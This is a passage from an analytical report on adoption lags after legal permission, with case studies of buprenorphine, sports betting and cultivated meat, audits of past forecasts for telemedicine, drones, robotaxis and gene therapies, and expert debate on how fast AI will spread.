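| Patients starting treatment | 46,500 | 48,200 | +4% |
| Patients per prescriber | About 20 | About 16 | −20% |

The 42,100 existing prescribers could have treated more patients before the licence ended. At 30 patients each, they could have served about 1.26 million people, 50% more than they did. The limits may still have stopped some busy clinics from growing, but they can't have been the main obstacle nationally.

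There was also a medical need. About 5.7 million Americans have opioid use disorder, and fewer than 30% of them receive medication for it, according to *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*. But people who need treatment may not seek it, and clinics may not want to offer it. The Michigan researchers point to stigma and already overburdened primary care clinics.

The licence ended everywhere on the same day, so the national study has no comparison group. Hayes, Cash and colleagues (2025) used an interrupted time series in *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*. The median number of prescribers per month rose 8% in the year after the change, while the number of patients fell 3%. Their estimate is consistent with an immediate rise in prescriptions of at most about 3%. But prescriptions had been declining since 2020, and if fewer people were seeking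 treatment, ending the licence could have prevented a larger fall. Hayes and colleagues could not check this.

One year may also be too short. Chua told ABC News, in *More doctors can prescribe a leading addiction treatment*, that a bigger increase in patients might take longer. But the partial loosening of 2021 had a similar result. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* studied 33 communities across four states and found that the number of licensed clinicians grew faster in three of the states, but the number of patients generally did not increase.

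The best evidence that something besides the law limited treatment comes from Michigan, where a programme offered free consultations and training to clinicians who prescribed buprenorphine. It reached the state's 83 counties gradually from 2017. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after the programme reached a county, with no similar rise in counties still waiting for it. The study ended in 2020, when prescribers still needed a licence, so practical support increased treatment without any change in the law. However, the counties did not join in random order, and those with more interest in the programme may have joined first.

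Hayes and colleagues cite a very different result from France, where medication treatment rose by more than 95% between 1995 and 1999, after the country deregulated buprenorphine. The United States removed its last restriction after two decades of loosening, when more than 800,000 people a month were already taking the drug, so that restriction was probably holding back less demand.

### Sports betting after the Supreme Court's decision

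A 1992 federal law stopped most American states from authorising sports betting, though Nevada kept the legal betting it already had. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck the law down, leaving each state to decide. Eight states had legal betting by the end of that year, 30 by the end of 2021, and 39 jurisdictions by the end of 2025, according to Track360's *Sports Betting Statistics 2026*, a vendor's compilation.

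The national totals below come from the American Gaming Association, a trade group. Front Office Sports reported the 2022 total and the growth rate used to calculate the 2021 total. S&P Global (2024) reported the 2023 total, Front Office Sports' *Americans Bet $148 Billion on Sports in 2024, Up 23.6%* reported the 2024 total, and Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025* reported the 2025 total. The Nevada figures come from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV).

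| Year | Legal bets nationally | Nevada | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $5 billion | $4.9 billion | Very little |
| 2019 | About $13 billion | $5.3 billion | $8 billion |
| 2020 | About $22 billion | $4.3 billion | $17 billion |
| 2021 | About $58 billion | $8.2 billion | $50 billion |
| 2022 | $93 billion | $8.7 billion | $84 billion |
| 2023 | $120 billion | $8.3 billion | $112 billion |
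| 2024 | $148 billion | $7.9 billion | $140 billion |
| 2025 | $167 billion | $8.1 billion | $159 billion |

Nevada serves as a comparison group because sports betting was legal there throughout. A general boom in gambling, or boredom during the pandemic, should have raised betting there too. Betting in Nevada did rise by 66% between 2017 and 2025, but this was far less than the growth in states that had just legalised it. Texas and California can serve as a second comparison group because they still had no legal sports betting when Awful Announcing reviewed the 2024 figures.

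Growth also followed each state's opening date. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Summary of State and Local Tax Revenue Shows Nationwide Surge* (2025) reports that Ohio opened its betting market on 1 January 2023 and collected $39 million in betting tax in the first quarter. North Carolina opened in March 2024 and collected $38 million in its first full quarter. New York, which taxes operators' revenue at 51%, has regularly collected more than $200 million a quarter since online betting began in January 2022.

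These figures cover only legal betting. Many Americans already bet with illegal bookmakers or foreign websites, and some of the $159 billion moved from there, so the figures can't show how much total gambling grew. The amounts wagered also overstate what gamblers spend, because someone who wins $100 and stakes it again adds to the total twice. Operators kept about 10% of the money wagered in 2025.

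The illegal market was a useful clue for forecasters, because people who break the law to get a product show that they want it at its current price and that someone can supply it. In 2024 more than 95% of legal betting was online, using phones that gamblers already owned, so a company with a licence and working software could serve a whole state at once. A state that licensed only casinos probably left most of the demand unserved.

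### Cultivated meat: approval followed by bans

Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in steel tanks. Singapore allowed its sale in December 2020, and the United States did so in June 2023, when it approved chicken from two Californian companies. Two expensive American restaurants briefly served it, according to Fortune (2024).

Florida banned the manufacture and sale of cultivated meat in May 2024, and Alabama followed. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* lists five more states with bans: Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* adds a temporary ban in South Dakota, passed in 2026. A sponsor of Florida's ban told The Christian Science Monitor that his main motive was safety but that he also wanted to protect the state's farmers. A federal appeals court left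 Florida's ban in force in March 2026, but a claim about interstate commerce remains, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026).

Comparing states with and without bans shows little about the bans' effect, because almost nobody could buy cultivated meat in either group. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), by a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, describes the American market in 2025 as salmon in a few restaurants and a limited sale of one pork product at a Californian grocer. The bans therefore removed very little existing use. Six years after Singapore's approval, cultivated meat has not come close to 1% of any national meat market, so its adoption lag remains censored.

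Investment figures also suggest that the industry's problems began before the bans. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* puts funding at $989 million in 2021, $807 million in 2022 and $177 million in 2023. The 78% fall in 2023 came in the year of the American approval, before any state had passed a ban. One investor says in the article that approvals "are no longer fundable milestones". AgFunderNews and GFI disagree about whether funding recovered in 2025, but both put it at less than a tenth of the 2021 figure. Venture capital for other food businesses was also shrinking, so the fall doesn't only reflect investors' opinion of cultivated meat.

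Cost was probably the binding constraint. Conventional chicken can cost a dollar a pound to produce, according to the same investor. Aleph Farms, an Israeli company, cites an analysis projecting a cost of $6.45 a pound for its beef at larger-scale production. At the end of 2025, the world's largest cultivated meat plant, in Sydney, had a total capacity of only 35,000 litres.

The bans could matter much more later. About 22% of Americans live in the eight states that have them, so if the bans last, they would cap national adoption at roughly 78%. They may also deter investors now, but funding had already fallen so far that this effect is hard to detect.

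### Why betting grew and the others did not

| | Pharmacist contraception | Buprenorphine | Sports betting | Cultivated meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing demand | High for the product, low for a new way to get it | Great medical need, but many people not seeking treatment | Large illegal market | High for meat, untested at this price |
| Ready suppliers | Thousands of pharmacies | 42,100 prescribers, and many more who became eligible | Casinos and online companies | A few small plants |
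| Payment | Often a $45 fee paid by the patient | Usually insurance | The gambler pays at once | The diner pays a high price |
| Training | A course and certificate | Eight hours, now required for all controlled drugs | None for customers | Staff still developing the process |
| Profit to the provider | Little or none | No special reward | About 7–10% of stakes | Mostly losses |
| Early result | 5–11% of pharmacies after a year | 2% more patients after a year | Legal bets more than doubled by 2019 | A few restaurants |

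Sports betting lacked only legal permission. Telemedicine was in a similar position in 2020, though the pandemic also created urgent demand for it.

In the two medical cases, more providers gained the right to offer a service, but they had little financial reason to advertise it or reorganise their work around it. Betting companies earned money from each new customer and spent heavily to attract more. Profit may therefore be the most important difference, but betting also had the easiest product to deliver and the most obvious unmet demand. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as they were chosen for their contrasting results.

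A rise in providers is also a poor early sign of wider use. A forecaster who watched only the number of buprenorphine prescribers would have badly overestimated the effect on treatment.

### Technologies that are not ready when permission arrives

Natural experiments work best when the product is ready before the law permits it. If the product doesn't yet work well or costs too much, use stays near zero whether or not it is legal, and the comparison can't show how much the law will matter later. A researcher who compared robotaxi rides in Nevada and its neighbours in 2013, a year after Google received its test licence, would have found none anywhere and might have concluded that the law was irrelevant. In 2023, California's approval of paid driverless rides led to rapid growth in their use in San Francisco.

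Early permission can also help a technology mature by letting companies test it, learn from mistakes and raise money. Those benefits may take years to appear, by which time many other things have changed. They also spread to other places. If Waymo's time in Phoenix helped it in San Francisco, a study using California as the comparison group for Arizona would miss part of the effect of Arizona's permissive rules. Measuring what American cultivated meat companies have gained from Singapore's approval would run into the same problem, because firms everywhere can learn from products sold there.

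## Past forecasts compared with outcomes

Companies and public agencies have forecast how much telemedicine, drones, robotaxis and gene therapies would grow and by when, and enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts. The ratios below divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio of 0.1 means the outcome was a tenth of what was forecast, and a ratio of 2 means it was twice as much.

### Telemedicine spending

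In 2000 Congress extended Medicare's payments for telemedicine to more rural patients. Inside Health Policy's *Advocates Working To Ease CBO Scoring Of Telehealth Legislation* (2017) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had expected this to cost up to $150 million over five years, but that it cost only $57 million over 14. Actual spending was therefore 38% of the $150 million, but this understates the forecasting error because the spending had almost three times as long to build up.

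The outcome figure comes from Medicare data obtained by the Center for Telehealth and eHealth Law (CTeL), a research group. AJMC's *Medicare reimbursed nearly 14m for telemedicine last year* reports that the data show $57.6 million in payments from 2001 to 2014, including $13.9 million in 2014. That leaves $43.7 million for the first 13 years. If yearly spending never fell, payments in the first five years totaled at most about $17 million, so the ratio is at most 0.11.

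CBO's figure is harder to trace to an official document. *CBO Estimate of Direct Spending in H.R. 5291* (Crippen, 2000), a letter from CBO's director about a related House bill, gives totals for groups of Medicare changes but no separate figure for telehealth. The $150 million figure therefore rests on later accounts. Their source seems to be CTeL, which hoped to persuade CBO that telemedicine saves money.

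Medicare forecast in the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal, that it would spend $20 million on telemedicine in the 2002 financial year, rising by $10 million a year to $60 million in 2006. The forecast totals $200 million over the five years, for a ratio of at most 0.08. Yearly spending took more than 15 years to reach the level Medicare had expected within five. It was still only $29 million in 2016, according to Open Minds' *Medicare Telemedicine Spending Rises 28% Between 2015 & 2016*, and $130 million by 2019, according to MedPAC (2023), though the two sources may not count exactly the same services.

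Officials seem to have expected too many clinics to take part. They probably did not mistake a narrow permission for a broad one, because the law's rural limits were known when they made these forecasts. Under the 2001 rule, the clinic where the patient sat received at most $20 a visit. A clinic that hosted ten patients a week would have earned at most about $10,400 a year towards equipment, a room and staff time. Even after visits had grown more than sixfold in six years, only about 68,000 people in Medicare used telemedicine in 2014, according to MedPAC's *Telehealth services and the Medicare program* (2016).

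CBO later explained its method in answers reproduced in Benton's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine*, stressing payment rates and whether remote visits would replace other care or add to it. Those are reasonable considerations, but the error in the 2000 forecast was mostly in the number of visits.

In 2017, telehealth advocates cited the forecasting error as a reason for CBO to lower its estimates for new bills. Medicare dropped the rural limit in 2020 during the pandemic, and telemedicine spending reached $1.9 billion in a single quarter, more than nine times what Medicare had once forecast for a five-year period.

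### Drone sales, fleets and pilots

The FAA has forecast commercial drone use every year since 2016. Its most quoted forecast, made in March 2016 and reported by Insurance Journal, was that yearly sales of commercial drones would rise from 600,000 to 2.7 million by 2020. That September, *FAA contemplating whether millions of drones will fill skies* (Lowy, 2016) reported a forecast of more than 1.3 million licensed pilots by 2020.

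Later forecasts and outcomes come from UAS Vision's *FAA Forecasts Growth of Commercial and Hobbyist UAS*, McNabb's *The FAA's Aerospace Forecast is Out* (2019), and the FAA's evaluation of its past forecasts in the 2024 to 2044 edition. The registered drone figures include many drones that their owners no longer fly, and the pilot figures include every certificate issued so far.

| Forecast made | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
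|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Commercial drones sold in 2020 | 2.7 million | Fewer than 843,000 registered in all years to 2023 | Below 0.31 |
| March 2016 | Commercial fleet five years after the new rule | 542,500 | About 622,000 registered at the end of 2021 | 1.1 |
| By September 2016 | Pilots at the end of 2016 | 15,000 | 20,362 | 1.4 |
| September 2016 | Pilots by 2020 | More than 1.3 million | Fewer than 249,000 | Below 0.19 |
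| 2017 | Commercial fleet in 2021 | 442,000 (range 237,900 to 1.62 million) | About 622,000 registered | 1.4 |
| 2017 | Pilots in 2021 | 281,300 (range 211,000 to 422,000) | About 249,000 | 0.89 |
| 2018 | Commercial fleet at the end of 2018 | 158,900 | 277,000 registered | 1.7 |
| 2018 | Pilots at the end of 2018 | 106,000 | 116,027 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | Pilots in 2023 | Almost 350,000 | 368,883 | 1.05 |
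| 2023 | Registered commercial fleet in 2023 | 805,448 | 842,460 | 1.05 |

No agency counts sales, so the first ratio is only an upper limit. It assumes that nearly everyone who buys a commercial drone registers it.

The same FAA report of March 2016 greatly overestimated sales, but its fleet forecast was close to the number of drones later registered. In 2017 the FAA forecast a fleet of 327,000 for 2020, which looked like a cut of more than two million from the year before. According to McNabb, an FAA manager told reporters that part of the drop came from forecasting drones in operation instead of sales. Sales can far exceed the fleet because operators replace their drones often. The 2016 fleet forecast looks less accurate when compared with drones in use, since the FAA estimated that about 361,000 were active in 2023, two thirds of what the 2016 report had forecast for 2021.

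The FAA was much less accurate about what people would use the drones for. Its 2016 forecast of each use's share appears below, beside estimates for 2023 by the Teal Group, a market research company. The categories don't match exactly, and the 2023 figure for inspection includes construction and energy.

| Use | Forecast share | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial inspection | 42% | 8% |
| Photography and real estate | 22% | 82% |
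| Agriculture | 19% | 6% |
| Insurance | 15% | 1.4% |
| Delivery | Not in the top five | 0.07% |

The line-of-sight rule may explain part of the shortfall in pipeline and power-line inspection, but it matters less to an insurance assessor looking at a damaged roof. Insurers may also hire photographers whose drones appear in a different row.

Delivery companies were as hopeful as the FAA. In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said on American television that the company's drones might deliver packages in four or five years. Amazon began regular drone deliveries in the United States in late 2022, about nine years after his statement.

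### Robotaxi targets

In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would join Waymo's fleet in the first two years of production, starting in 2020. They said this fleet could provide about a million trips on a typical day. The words "up to" and "could" make the statement hard to prove wrong, but newspapers and investors took it as a plan.

The figures work out to 50 trips per car per day. In early 2026 Waymo's cars made about 24, and at that rate all 20,000 Jaguars would have given fewer than half a million rides a day. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates for each city that add up to just over 3,600 Waymo cars of all types in September 2026.

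Tesla's forecasts were bolder. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He expected owners to receive the necessary software over the internet, so no new fleet would be needed. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer self-driving rides to half the American population by the end of the year, subject to regulators' approval.

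| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 | Just over 3,600 cars of all types in September 2026 | At most about 0.18, four years late |
| March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar | Capacity for a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 1,400 rides a day in May 2023 | About 0.001 |
| April 2019, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | 0 |
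| October 2021, General Motors | $50 billion in yearly revenue from Cruise by 2030 | General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 | 0 |
| July 2025, Tesla | Half the US population by the end of 2025 | Part of the Austin area, with an employee in the car | Below 0.02 |
| February 2026, Waymo | More than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | An estimated 550,000 to 700,000 in November 2026 | 0.55–0.7, with a month left |

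Waymo's target for 2026 was far more realistic than the others. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, announced it in February, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week (Claims Journal, 2026). She noted that trips had quadrupled in 2025. Reaching the target required them to grow only two and a half times.

Growth had already slowed by then. Weekly rides had risen from 250,000 in April 2025 to 400,000 ten months later, a factor of 1.6. Another ten months at that pace would bring them to 640,000 in December 2026, well within the range of current estimates. Extending the most recent trend would have produced a better forecast than relying on the company's target or its growth over the whole previous year.

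By September, Waymo's fleet was clearly too small to provide one million rides a week. Hubbard found 357,000 weekly rides in California, which left about 643,000 for the rest of the country. Waymo had roughly 1,500 cars there, and each would have had to give about 60 rides a day. Waymo had meanwhile expanded from six cities to 14, by Compton's count, but several of the new ones had only dozens of cars, so the number of cities was a poor guide to the number of rides.

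### Gene therapy patients

Casey Quinn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere made the best-known forecast for gene therapies. In *Estimating the Clinical Pipeline of Cell and Gene Therapies* (2019), they took the treatments then in trials, applied typical rates of success and delay, and estimated how many eligible Americans would receive each one. They concluded that 30 to 60 products would have treated about 350,000 patients by 2030, and expected about half of the launches to be for certain blood cancers.

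Most patients so far have received those cancer treatments, which include Kymriah. Two FDA officials, Nicole Verdun and Peter Marks, wrote in January 2024 that American patients had received more than 27,000 doses of the six approved products. Other gene therapies, such as Zolgensma, add a few thousand at most. The ratio at the end of 2023 was therefore about 0.08 to 0.09.

The forecast of 350,000 patients by the end of 2030 will almost certainly prove too high, although its patients were always likely to come late in the decade, as more products launched. If the total has doubled since 2023, to about 60,000, doctors would have to treat more than 70,000 people a year from 2027 through 2030 to reach 350,000. That is more people each year than in all the years so far combined.

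One reason is that regulators have approved fewer products than experts expected. In January 2019 Marks and Scott Gottlieb, who then led the FDA, predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. It approved about six new ones in 2025, or 0.3 to 0.6 times the forecast. They presumably overestimated because they expected more treatments to succeed in trials.

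### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about fast adoption, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050. For many of them, he gave the earliest year in which he thought the event could happen.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted driverless taxi services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
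| The same in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in a limited area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo was doing roughly this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | 2027 | About 8% in 2024 |

Brooks was close on the ten cities but about eight years too pessimistic about the San Francisco service, if "driverless" has its ordinary meaning. He has argued that cars that depend on help from remote staff are not fully driverless, a distinction passengers probably would not notice. Under that stricter definition, his 2032 prediction might still be right.

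Predictions of the form "no earlier than 2032" favour a sceptic, because they are wrong only if the event comes sooner and remain correct if it never comes. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2040" for every new technology would have an excellent record for years, because most of them would stay rare. Brooks's scorecards are therefore good evidence against companies' boldest promises but are little help in estimating how long adoption takes.

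Sceptics can also easily extrapolate too far from a slow start. In his January 2023 scorecard, Brooks expected progress to be slower overall than he had thought in 2018. Waymo's public rides then grew from about 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 100,000 a week by August 2024.

### Forecasts that were too low

Sports betting is the clearest example of a forecast that underestimated the effect of legal permission. In 2017, before the Supreme Court's decision, the consultancy Eilers & Krejcik Gaming estimated that legal betting could spread to 32 states and bring in about $6 billion a year by 2023. The number of states was about right, but operators' revenue in 2023 was nearly $11 billion, about 1.8 times the forecast.

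The underestimate for mobile phones was much larger. *The Economist* reported in 1999 that AT&T had asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000, and that McKinsey had answered 900,000. In 2000, the United States alone had about 109 million subscribers, roughly 120 times as many. The original study isn't public, and people who retell the story disagree about whether the forecast covered America or the world, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

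Forecasts for solar power are much better documented. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs fell to about 20% of their starting level, compared with 77% under the average projection.

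Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. They compared experts' estimates with simple extrapolations of past costs for several energy technologies. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case, but the extrapolations came closer.

Audits of broader collections of forecasts find errors in both directions. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had judges score 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had appeared by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, covers several hundred forecasts and reports that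 quantitative methods and shorter horizons gave more accurate results. Neither audit tested whether forecasts made just after a legal approval were less accurate than others.

### What explains the errors

Some of the worst forecasts came soon after legal permission. General Motors gave its $50 billion forecast within a week after California approved Cruise's first driverless service for the public, although it had already planned the investor event. The forecast of 1.3 million drone pilots came less than a month after the FAA began issuing licences.

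The pilot forecast shows how a new permission can mislead forecasters. Lowy reported that 5,080 people had passed the exam by 16 September 2016. That was about 280 a day since the rule took effect on 29 August, but many of them had probably been waiting years for the chance. The rate fell to about 145 a day over the rest of 2016. Even the initial rate would have produced only about 450,000 pilots by the end of 2020, so the FAA must also have expected the rate to rise steeply.

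In 2017 and again in 2019, the FAA forecast the number of pilots four or five years ahead, under much the same rules as when it made its September 2016 forecast. The ratios for the two later forecasts were 0.89 and 1.05, compared with less than 0.19 for the 2016 one. The main difference was that the FAA by then had months or years of data on how many people took the exam. Forecasts made at the moment of first permission may therefore be risky less because of the permission itself than because there is no record of use.

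Technical optimism explains Tesla's error far better than permission does. Musk said in 2019 that he expected approval in at least one place the following year, and Texas already allowed driverless cars. Tesla still had no car that could safely carry passengers without supervision in 2020, and when it opened its Austin service in 2025, an employee rode along. By the end of that year, it had not applied for the permits it would have needed to offer driverless rides in California. Technical optimism also accounts for much of Waymo's shortfall after 2018. But it can't be the general explanation either, because telemedicine and small camera drones already worked when officials overestimated them.

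Companies have a commercial reason to be optimistic, which may explain why their forecasts are so often too high. Less than two weeks after the 2019 event, Tesla began raising more than $2 billion from investors. All six company forecasts in the robotaxi table were too high or look certain to be. The FAA, which has no commercial interest in drones, made errors in both directions. But forecasters without a commercial interest can be just as far off. CBO's and Medicare's telemedicine forecasts were at least nine times too high, a larger error than in Waymo's target for 2026.

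Forecasters' record looks worse than it is because people remember the errors better than the accurate forecasts. People still quote the forecast of 2.7 million drone sales, but few remember that the same report forecast a fleet of 542,500. People remembered the mistaken telemedicine forecast partly because advocates found it useful. A list of famous forecasts therefore doesn't measure how often forecasters are wrong. The FAA's series is more informative because it includes routine forecasts. Seven of its ten ratios lie between 0.89 and 1.4, and both ratios below 0.5 date from 2016, the year the general rule took effect.

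## Expert views on whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Some experts expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Others think it has already avoided most of the obstacles that slowed robotaxis and gene therapies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the speed of AI's spread among the main causes of disagreement about its future. The question is difficult partly because "AI" covers uses as different as drafting an email, prescribing a drug and designing the next AI model, and only some of these need a regulator's permission.

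### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades. Researchers first invent a better method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use it. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so AI can improve suddenly without a sudden jump in its use.

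Safety is one limit on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing.

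Organisations also change slowly. Factory owners gained little at first from electric motors. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Companies adopting AI have a similar problem, because much of what their staff know is not written down where a model could learn it.

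The evidence on safety is strongest for decisions about health or liberty, and most of the 50 uses involved older predictive software. It is less relevant to office work with a general-purpose assistant.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They stressed that releasing a product to millions of people does not mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports both sides of the debate, because it shows that habits can hold back a free and better product for a year, but also that a company can remove the obstacle for everyone at once by changing the product.

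### How much people use AI at work

The figure people quote most often as evidence of fast adoption comes from the polling company Gallup, which found that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites it in its opening lines. Gallup has since published higher numbers. The table combines results from North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026), which gives 21% for 2023, *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp), Gallup's February 2026 survey and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp).

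| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | Not given | Not given |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly half | About a quarter | 12% |
| February 2026 | Not given | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |

The headline figure includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Daily use is much lower, but it almost doubled in a year.

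The share of work hours spent using AI is a better measure of its spread than the share of workers who use it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed people used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. For users with a 40-hour job, that is an average of five to six hours a week. The time saved equalled 2.2% of all work hours, or about 53 minutes a week per full-time worker, averaged across users and non-users.

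Narayanan and Kapoor had cited an estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours for August 2024. The share therefore rose by at least 80% in under two years but is still small. Evidence that AI has changed how organisations work is also limited. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how they collaborate.

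### The case for fast adoption

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the opposing view. In its scenario, superhuman AI has a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The case for short adoption lags depends on three premises, some better supported than others.

**AI runs on devices that people already own.** This is largely true, and it removes an obstacle that slowed earlier technologies. Appel and colleagues note that personal computers took 20 years from their mass-market launch in 1981 to reach most American homes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Telemedicine and online betting also ran on existing devices, and both grew very quickly once the law and payment rules allowed.

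Narayanan and Kapoor point out that comparing AI with computers makes AI's spread look more impressive than it is, because a computer was a large purchase and anyone can try a chatbot for free. The devices people use to reach chatbots are also unevenly distributed. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

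**Most uses need no prior approval.** Gallup found that among employees who use AI, 51% use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general problem-solving. No regulator has to approve any of these uses, so there is no first permission from which to measure a lag. The lag can instead be measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Generative AI reached 1% of American work hours within three and a half years of that date and has not yet reached 10%.

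The case for faster adoption is weaker for the highest-stakes uses. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023, even though no law required approval for that either. Doctors remain liable for their mistakes, which may explain some of their caution.

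**Capable AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption.** A good enough system could connect itself to a company's old software, train the staff and suggest a better way to organise the work. The economist Anton Korinek made a version of this argument to Appel and colleagues. Skilled workers figured out how to use earlier technologies, and AI might now do part of that job itself.

This premise is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic sells AI to businesses and so has an incentive to expect fast adoption, yet its own researchers found that some firms may first need to spend heavily on collecting and modernising their data. The share of employees who told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI rose from 41% to 47% in one quarter of 2026, but the survey can't show whether better AI caused the rise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the remaining obstacles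 are outside the AI system, in law, institutions and competing interests, where a better model doesn't help.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. A gradual start is weak evidence for either side, because an S-shaped curve begins slowly whether takeoff is two or twenty years away.

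### Three groups of uses

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer when AI's uses are separated by who can say no.

| Group | Examples | Who decides | Main obstacles | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | Writing, research, most programming | Workers and employers | Habits, unwritten knowledge, reorganising work | 6.3% of US work hours in May 2026 |
| Licence or product approval needed | Robotaxis, diagnostic software, prescribing | Regulators, and often insurers | Safety evidence, payment, supply | About 1% of US ride-hailing in late 2026; AI eye tests for about 0.05% of Americans with diabetes a year in 2021–2023 |
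| Inside AI companies | Writing research code, designing and running experiments | The company itself | Computing power, quality of the AI's work | Progress at Anthropic an estimated 1.7 times as fast because of AI |

Which uses of AI need approval can change. A chatbot that a doctor consults needs no approval in most places, but a company that sold the same model as a diagnostic device would need it. Governments could also begin to regulate how AI companies use their own models.

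Robotaxis, drones and gene therapies are a fair reference class for the second group but a poor one for AI companies' internal use, where the same organisation develops, buys and uses the model. Such a company can use a new model before anyone outside has access to it, and its staff already have the necessary skills and computers.

### AI research and the November 2026 forecast

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the wait for the next model, which could then speed up research further. This loop doesn't depend on hospitals, taxi passengers or office workers adopting AI. It would also barely show up in national surveys. If 10,000 American researchers used AI for every hour of their work, they would add only about 0.006 percentage points to the share of US work hours in which people use AI.

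The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026 because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores. After October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many (95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current extra speed.

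In the group's announcement, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (roughly 1 + 80% × 0.9 = 1.72). At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes about seven months.

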